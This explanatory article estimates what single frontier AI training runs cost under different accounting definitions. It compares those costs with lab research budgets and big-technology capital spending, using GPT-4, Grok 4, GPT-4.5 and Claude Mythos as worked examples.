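# How much could be spent on a single AI training run, compared with AI lab spending and big-technology research budgets

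## Training runs and the accounting terms behind the comparison

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence model. A developer feeds data into a very large mathematical function and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it does its task well. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2026, leading AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is advanced models, spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions.

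The answer matters because developers have made much of their progress by using more compute, or computing work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the inputs to AI, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026) that the compute behind frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing roughly accounts for the difference, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over five. Most of the growth has therefore come from higher spending, and it can continue only as long as someone has the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the leading labs' planned infrastructure at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits and possibly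 more than they can raise themselves.

### What a run consists of

Most of the work in a language model's run has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to correct for it. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text. In post-training, which follows, the model may learn from worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or attempt tasks and receive a score for each attempt (reinforcement learning). A released model can therefore result from a series of training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count the whole series as the final training run. When a developer has released both a base model and a tuned version of it, they count the base model's compute once.

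AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Analysts now state the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents". One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Operators stack chips in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of these racks, with the cooling and power supply they need. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on about 25,000 chips of the generation before the H100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.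 The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The sum is simple:

size of run = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak a run achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a close relative of the H100 with slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers. Because of differences in utilisation, two developers can spend the same amount on the same chips and one can get twice as much computation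 from its run as the other.

A developer uses a great deal of compute before the final training run begins. Researchers train small models to see which ideas work and whether they still work at larger scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. Research compute includes all of this plus the final run, which made up less than half of the total at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. Research compute can grow even when the final run shrinks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once the experiments are included.

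Inference is running a finished model, mostly to answer users. It needs the same sort of chips as training and often the same data centres, so a company's total compute bill doesn't show how much it spends on training. Reinforcement learning and making artificial data both require a model to generate text, which is technically inference, but the cost belongs with research compute because the purpose is to build a model. Companies also choose their own categories. OpenAI's 2024 figures, which the press reported from investor documents, listed "training" and "research" compute separately. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI distinguished them, so it added them together.

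### Stocks, yearly flows and single projects

The dollar figures come in three forms that cannot be compared directly. A data centre is a stock, which a company builds once and then has for years. A research budget is a flow, measured in dollars per year. A training run is a project with a beginning and an end.

The cost of building a data centre is easily confused with the cost of a training run. A May 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at an estimated $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. A training run that fills such a data centre might occupy it for four months, after which the chips are free for other work. If a lab had a research budget of $10 billion a year, counting the full $38 billion as the cost of the run would wrongly suggest that it used nearly four years of the budget.

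To convert the stock into a yearly cost, Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and buildings, then adds running costs and a return for whoever put up the capital. This comes to $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt. A third of a year costs about $2.8 billion, or 28% of the invented lab's annual budget. These figures exclude the profit a landlord would want. The estimate is for a simplified site with only one type of Nvidia server, and it depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

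The $38 billion would pay for thirteen such runs, but only one after another, over more than four years, on aging chips. Treating it as a training budget is therefore the opposite mistake. A run also has no annual rate of its own, so comparing it with a yearly budget requires deciding how many runs the budget must cover that year and what else it must pay for.

### One purchase, several figures

Company accounts also complicate the comparison, because the same chips appear under different headings and in different years. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips and writes off the price in equal parts over five years. It uses half of the chips for research and half to serve customers. For four months, it uses a quarter of all the chips, taken from the research half, for one training run.

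| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Money spent in a year on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres | $10 billion in the first year, then nothing |
| Depreciation | The part of an asset's price that accountants charge to each year of its life | $2 billion a year for five years |
| Research and development expense | The yearly cost of research in the income statement: salaries, rented compute, depreciation on research equipment | $1 billion of the depreciation, plus salaries and other research costs |
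| Cloud rental | The fee for using another company's chips by the hour | None; for the run alone, about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour |
| Purchase commitment | A contract to pay for compute in future years | None; a contract to rent $3 billion of capacity a year for ten years would be a $30 billion commitment |

The run's share of the depreciation is about $170 million. A quarter of the $2 billion annual depreciation is $500 million, and four months of that is about $170 million, or 1.7% of what the company paid for the chips.

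The figure is also low because it covers only the chips. At the H100's launch price, the $10 billion would buy about 294,000 chips, and the run would use about 73,500 of them. That is within Epoch AI's estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5, which it estimates trained for 90 to 165 days. Electricity, including for cooling, adds about $20 million at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour used in Epoch AI's data-centre model. This brings the run's amortised cost, meaning its share of the hardware's price plus energy, to about $190 million. Counting interest raises the cost further. Epoch AI's annual charge for servers is 24 cents per dollar of purchase price, including a return on capital, compared with 20 cents under five-year depreciation. At 24 cents, the run's chip cost rises from $170 million to $200 million.

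Renting the same chips for the same four months would take about 215 million chip-hours. Epoch AI gives $2 as the general price of an H100-hour for 2024, with a range of $1.50 to $3. The rental would cost $430 million at $2 an hour, and $320 million to $640 million across the range. A cloud company has to recover the cost of buildings, networks, staff, borrowed money and idle hours, and it wants a profit. The same run can therefore be correctly reported as costing an owner $170 million in wear on the chips or a customer $430 million in rent.

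The five-year depreciation period is also a choice. The run's share of the depreciation would be about $280 million over three years, or about $120 million over seven. The choice depends on more than physical wear, because a chip can be too old for the largest training runs and still be useful for inference. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. An owner who depreciates chips over five years is therefore expecting to use them for other work toward the end of that period.

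Capital expenditure and research expense overlap across years because part of this year's spending on chips is counted as depreciation in the research expense of later years. Adding the two together over several years therefore counts the same chips twice. A company that rents its chips reports no capital expenditure on them. If the company in the example had rented chips for this one run, it would have reported $430 million of research expense and no chip purchase for the same model.

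Purchase commitments are the easiest figures to misread because they are the largest and make the headlines. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, in the November 2026 version of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of that, less than 8%, falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and that the last payments come in 2045. Anthropic's actual expense for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $900.9 billion is therefore not a measure of current spending, but it is more than an intention to spend, because some of the contracts may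 oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use.

### Who pays

AI labs mostly rent their compute. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024, so its cloud bill was its compute budget. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Renting spares a lab the up-front price of a data centre but makes it dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first. All three are also shareholders in Anthropic and customers for its models. To reduce its dependence, Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres. Anthropic will still lease the compute, but its position will be closer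 to an owner's.

Compute, meaning chips and computing time, made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the AI companies for which Epoch AI had a breakdown in January 2026. The rest went to staff and other costs, and some of the compute was used for inference rather than training.

The large technology companies mostly own their chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, are hyperscalers, companies with very large data centres that rent out capacity. Meta builds on a similar scale, chiefly for its own use. These companies' capital expenditure is far bigger than any lab's budget, but it buys capacity for many purposes. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and some of the rest runs recommendation systems and other internal services. At Meta, the software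 that picks posts and advertisements used roughly half of the AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Some of the money does not yield usable compute in the year it is spent, because it goes to upkeep or to leases and power contracts for later capacity, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. Dividing a hyperscaler's capital expenditure by the price of a run assumes that the company would give up its other businesses for one model.

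SpaceX fits neither description neatly. According to Epoch AI, it builds data centres, trains its own models through its AI division, the former xAI, and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Money one company spends on a data centre can therefore end up supporting a competitor's training run, and adding SpaceX's construction costs to Anthropic's rent would count the same chips twice.

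Lenders and investors help fund both labs and owners. Free cash flow is the usual measure of whether a company can fund its own capital expenditure. Epoch AI uses the companies' own definition, which is cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment. When free cash flow falls to zero, a company has to fund any further capital expenditure from savings or outside money. In July 2026, the five largest hyperscalers were already turning to debt, share sales and large leases as their capital expenditure outpaced their cash flow. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, includes Meta and Oracle in this group.

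Some of this borrowing does not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the common arrangement. Several sponsors put equity into a separate company, which borrows the rest and builds or buys the data centre. The hyperscaler usually holds a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract to take the capacity. Its payments service the debt, which private credit funds and other institutional investors hold. The hyperscaler gets the use of a new data centre but records the cost as operating expense over several years instead of as capital expenditure.

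## What one training run costs, under four definitions

The cost of a training run can mean the owner's amortised cost, the customer's rental cost, the purchase cost or the development cost. Purchase cost is the price of the whole cluster, the connected set of chips that does the training, even though those chips will do other work afterwards. Development cost adds the experiments, failed attempts and staff that led to the final run. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on the definition.

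### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The four GPT-4 figures below draw on *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They studied 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the world's ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Two of the figures are their estimates for GPT-4, and the other two apply their averages across models to GPT-4.

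| Definition | GPT-4 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised | $40 million | Lost value of chips, servers and network during the final run, plus energy |
| Rental | About $80 million, if GPT-4 was typical | The same chip-hours at public cloud prices |
| Development | About $140 million to $190 million, if GPT-4 was typical | Hardware and energy for all experiments and the final run, plus research staff |
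| Purchase | $800 million | The whole cluster: chips, servers and network |

The amortised figure starts from the purchase price and counts only the value the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which leaves it worth about 72% of its price after a year. They calculate the loss during a run at a yearly rate of about 32% of the chips' value when the run begins. This is slightly higher than the 28% lost over a full year because the loss is steepest at the start. If, in round numbers, GPT-4's chips were two years old when training began and training took three months, the $800 million cluster would have been worth about $420 million at the start, and three months of use would have cost about $34 million. Electricity would bring the total close to $40 million. Writing off the purchase price evenly over five years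 would give $40 million before electricity, so the depreciation method makes little difference in this case.

Rental estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think public cloud prices overstate what the largest developers pay, because those developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. A lab that rents still has to cover the cloud provider's costs and profit, so it probably pays an amount between the two estimates.

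Purchase cost matters most to a developer deciding whether it can compete at all, because someone has to buy the cluster before the first run can start. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is about 44 times the $800 million price of GPT-4's cluster. The comparison is loose because the $35 billion includes buildings and power equipment, which the $800 million leaves out, and because Anthropic might not use the whole site for one run.

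Development cost is the hardest of the four to estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimated it for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They multiplied the final run's compute by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failures, which gave a hardware cost of $90 million for GPT-4. For staff, they counted the contributors named in each model's paper, 284 for GPT-4, and assumed that the typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model. They put typical pay, including company shares, at $330,000 a year.

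Across the four models, hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Excluding equity pay, staff made up a third or less. If hardware made up a similar portion of GPT-4's development cost, the $90 million for hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million. That total excludes data acquisition and data-centre buildings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024). He did not say what the figure covered. It fits the development estimate well but is far too high for the amortised cost of the final run, so people who quote it as the cost of "training GPT-4" are probably including much of the research.

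Gemini Ultra shows how much a cost estimate depends on the price of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, more than twice the 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Yet Cottier and colleagues put its amortised cost at only $30 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. Google trained the model on TPUs, which it designs itself and does not sell, so it does not pay Nvidia's profit margin, but the chips have no market price. Cottier and colleagues valued the TPU v4 of 2021 at about $5,200, between an estimate of about $2,200 based on manufacturing costs and one of about $12,100 based on the price of comparable Nvidia chips. The lower estimate would have more than halved the chip cost and the higher one would have more than doubled it, so the $30 million is considerably less certain than the figure for GPT-4.

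### From operations to dollars

For most models since GPT-4, the starting point is an estimate of the number of operations. Denain and Wu convert it to a rental cost with a short formula:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip does in an hour, which has 3,600 seconds. Dividing the total operations in the run by that number gives the chip-hours needed, and the last step converts those chip-hours into a cost.

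Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a useful example because Epoch AI has estimated both its training compute and its cost. The compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, an H100 does about 1.25 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so the run takes about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $800 million. On 100,000 chips, the run would last about five and a half months.

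Neither the utilisation nor the price is public. The table shows how the cost of the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP varies across Denain and Wu's ranges for both. It also includes a row for 57% utilisation, which matters for Grok 4.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $840 million | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
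| 35% | 401 million | $600 million | $800 million | $1.20 billion |
| 57% | 246 million | $370 million | $490 million | $740 million |

Even if a run's size were known exactly, which in practice it isn't, the run could cost anywhere from $600 million to $2.8 billion within Denain and Wu's ranges.

Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at $490 million, well below the formula's $800 million. The gap comes from the number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI estimates at 246 million, rather than from their price, which it assumes is $1.90 to $2.20 each. To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in that many chip-hours, the chips would have to run at 57% of their peak speed.

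That is high, particularly for a model with a reinforcement learning stage, where utilisation is usually lower. The number format could explain it. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 operations a second for a model trained in an eight-bit format. Measured against that peak, Grok 4 would have needed a utilisation of only 37%. Epoch AI's estimate of either the operations or the chip-hours could also be wrong. It based both largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and it had to assume how much xAI had scaled up training since Grok 3. Without better information, $490 million to $800 million is a reasonable range for the run at about $2 per chip-hour.

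Epoch AI reached $490 million in two ways, once from rental prices and once from depreciation and electricity. The two estimates match even though renting was found to cost twice as much as owning, but that ratio was an average over older models, and it changes with rental prices and the assumed life of a chip. Electricity accounts for perhaps $40 million of the second estimate, based on an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The remaining $450 million comes to about $1.80 per chip-hour, or $16,000 per chip per year. That is nearly half the H100's launch price of about $34,000, so Epoch presumably included servers and networking and assumed the hardware loses value quickly.

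Outside estimates of Grok 4 also disagree on training emissions, which depend on chip-hours. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts them at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Epoch AI estimates about 154,000. Different assumptions about the power source may explain some of the gap, but careful estimates of the same run commonly differ by a factor of two.

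### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave a similar factor of 2.5, which suggests that the choice of definition affects the level of cost but not the trend. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are uncertain, raised the factor to about 3. On average, AI chips made up 44% of a run's amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

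From this trend, they forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023. Growth of 2.4 times a year for 3.8 years would multiply that by about 28, to $1.1 billion at the start of 2027.

Epoch AI has also published faster growth rates. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*, give a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year, and Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard gives 3.5. Small differences in the annual rate compound quickly. Had costs grown 3.5 times a year from the same $40 million, a run at the start of 2027 would cost $4.7 billion.

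Grok 4 came in slightly above the original trend. It cost an estimated $490 million, 12 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is growth of about 2.9 times a year, whereas the trend of 2.4 times a year would have predicted about $310 million. The highest publicly known cost has barely changed since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023 dollars, or around $400 million, well below $1 billion.

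The chart leaves out the leading models of 2026 because the information needed to estimate their costs is missing, so it doesn't show that spending on runs has levelled off.

### Why the recent figures are guesses

Developers have become less open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored the companies that build large general-purpose models out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may be because the index added new questions and companies that year. But Stanford HAI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that developers have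 not directly reported the compute used for recent American models.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. A rival that knows how much compute went into a model knows roughly what it would take to match it. Denain and Wu point out that even learning that something is possible helps a follower decide where to focus its effort. There may also be a legal motive, because the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for regulation, and a published figure would help to establish whether a model exceeds it. The legal motive is speculation, and for most developers the reason for withholding figures has to be inferred.

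Companies still disclose some information, but it tends to be informal and imprecise. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a note on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). The formula gives about $55 million for Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. This matches Anthropic's remark about cost but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI used that remark to estimate the FLOP.

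Outsiders have three main ways to estimate the size of a run. If they know the number of parameters and the amount of training data, they can calculate the number of operations directly. If they know the cluster and how long the run took, they can multiply the number of chips by the time. If they know neither, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI checked this last method against models whose compute is known and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computing raises their scores without any extra training.

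Two methods give very different costs for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. An estimate based on test scores puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $100 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI thought it had better evidence about the size of the cluster and the length of the run. The middle values of its ranges, about 63,000 chips and 122 days, give a cost of $370 million at the same hourly price and about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 3.6 times the estimate from test scores. The lowest values for chips, days and hourly price give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

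There is even less evidence for the models of 2026. The best available figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's capabilities, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that training it took around 10^27 FLOP. He based this guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. The analysis notes that the figure roughly matches Epoch AI's long-term trend, and it gives no estimates for other recent models because it found no reliable ones. A later revision halved Greenblatt's guess to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4.

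By the same formula and assumptions as before, a run of 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would cost $800 million to $1.6 billion. The upper figure is probably too high, because it uses 2024 prices for H100s. One year of improvement at the recent rate of 49% would reduce it to about $1.1 billion. The largest runs may well have reached a billion dollars in 2026, about when Cottier and colleagues expected, but the evidence is one researcher's guess about their size and assumptions about the price.

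The training cost of Claude Fable 5 is even harder to estimate. Anthropic calls it a "Mythos-class" model, which suggests a similar scale to Mythos but doesn't establish whether the two share a training run. Willison thought it might be the largest model yet from any company, based on its speed, price and breadth of knowledge, but Anthropic had said nothing about its size. A large model isn't necessarily expensive to train, since the cost also depends on the amount of training data.

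The cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6 models can't be estimated from their version number. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole number, until GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Two 100-fold increases from GPT-4 would give GPT-6 about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would cost around $340 billion on the assumptions above, far more than OpenAI could have spent. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than its predecessor, but that isn't enough to estimate a cost in dollars.

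The table brings together the figures for individual models. Except for Mythos Preview, the sizes are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from them.

| Model and release year | Size in FLOP | Cost | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | Amortised | Estimated by Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | Amortised, with an estimated chip cost | Estimated by Cottier and colleagues |
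| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | A few tens of millions | Not stated | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 or 2.3 × 10^26 | About $370 million | Rental | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Rental and amortised | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 | $800 million to $1.6 billion | Rental at 2024 prices | Calculated from a speculative size |

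### Where one run ends

Even if developers disclosed everything, analysts would still have to decide which costs belong to a run. This was clear when a developer pre-trained a model once, tuned it briefly and released it, because almost all of the cost was in pre-training. It is much less clear now that developers use long reinforcement learning stages and reuse older models.

Reinforcement learning also makes the number of operations a poor guide to cost, because its utilisation is so low. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. In a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, pre-training accounts for four-fifths of the operations, at 35% utilisation, and reinforcement learning for one-fifth, at 10%. At $2 an hour, pre-training costs $640 million and reinforcement learning $560 million, nearly half of the total. The run costs $1.2 billion,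 compared with $800 million if it were all pre-training. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore differ in cost by half or more, just because their developers divided the work differently.

A developer can make several released models from one base model, the product of pre-training. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its first reasoning models, the o-series, on GPT-4o and its smaller version, with additional training that used between 1% and 30% of the base models' compute. On Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, pre-training GPT-4o would have cost about $60 million at the usual 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Adding 1% to 30% more operations at 10% utilisation would cost between $2 million and $64 million. A reasoning model built this way might therefore have cost as little as $2 million, counting only the additional training, or as much as about $125 million, counting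 GPT-4o as well. The lower figure applies to OpenAI once it had GPT-4o, and the higher one to a newcomer that had to train its own base model first.

The same base can stay in use for a long time. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 uses the same pre-training as Opus 4.0. On this account, Anthropic lacked enough suitable hardware for thorough reinforcement learning when the first version came out, and caught up in later versions as Amazon installed new chips during 2025. Anthropic has not confirmed this. Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about $240 million by the formula. If the post is right, adding the full costs of both versions counts most of that $240 million twice.

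Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, and it is debatable whether part of the large model's cost should count toward the small one's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that its training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model". Without such a statement, a low figure for a model's training cost may leave out the cost of a larger model used to train it.

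Researchers deal with this by choosing a rule and keeping to it. Cottier and colleagues left out models that were tuned versions of others on their list. Denain and Wu count a shared base only once, which suits a comparison with a yearly budget because a developer pays for the base once, in the year it trains it. An estimate of how large a single model a developer could afford has to include every stage in the chain, even those paid for in earlier years.

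## How much of a developer's research compute goes into the final run

At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs together took between 10% and 23% of a year's spending on research compute. The rest went on tests, training data and models that were never released. Each company released several models that year, so its most expensive run took a smaller share than the combined figure.

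### What uses the rest of the compute

In small-scale tests, researchers train a model at several sizes, measure how badly each version predicts text, and extend the trend to the size they plan to build. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this measure pre-training loss and notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, has a dedicated team, Science of Scaling, for this work. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

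A hundred tests, each 1% of the size of the final run, cost roughly as much as the run itself. Developers also need some much larger tests, because the benefit of an idea can change with scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves more compute in larger runs. A small test would have understated its value.

Some full-size training runs also count as experiments instead of final runs because the developer abandons the model, even though the money spent is the same. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning a large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one.

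Running AI systems that carry out research is a newer use of research compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The first estimate was for OpenAI. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million.

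Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings disclosed what they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' released models, mostly by applying the cost formula given earlier to the number of operations.

A company pays for a model's compute some months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

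| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs, share | Final runs, dollars | Other research per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion, reported and adjusted by Epoch AI | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million, disclosed | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million, disclosed | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

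The shares are estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Denain and Wu had only ranges for utilisation and hourly price, and did not know the size of every run. They therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing plausible values at random each time. The ranges given earlier for pre-training utilisation and the price of a chip-hour run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so a fifth of the draws for each fell outside them.

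Denain and Wu used the same utilisation and price for every model within each draw, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low values would have partly cancelled out, and the totals would have looked more certain than they were.

### The largest single run

The 9.6% for OpenAI covers about a year of releases, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the first reasoning models. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, whose estimated rental cost of $370 million is 7.4% of the $5 billion and about three-quarters of what OpenAI spent on final runs. GPT-4o cost roughly $60 million, about 1% of the $5 billion.

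MiniMax's most expensive run was probably for Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu's central estimate is $18 million, or 13% of the company's research compute, compared with 22.6% for all its final runs combined.

A training run takes a larger share of research spending while it is under way than it does over the whole year. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, about a third of a year. If OpenAI spent evenly on research over the year, a run that took 7.4% of the annual total took about 22% of the spending during those months.

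### How firm the shares are

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, whose size MiniMax did not disclose in enough detail for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu's 90% range for its cost is $5 million to $51 million. They consider their central figure reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%). They note that 12.2% is too low because they removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the research behind them.

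The spending totals are also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's total for a full year that includes those months. If the remaining quarter of that year added $30 million, the share for final runs would be about 18.5%. The breakdown puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the previous half-year. Z.ai's spending could have risen that fast, but the two calculations may also define research compute differently. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only fees to outside providers, not equipment it owns, so the true share for its final runs is probably a little below 12.3%.

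OpenAI's total depends on Epoch AI's guess that the research cost was spread over two years. If it was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it. With no adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and final runs would account for 12%. The reports also relied on documents from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections.

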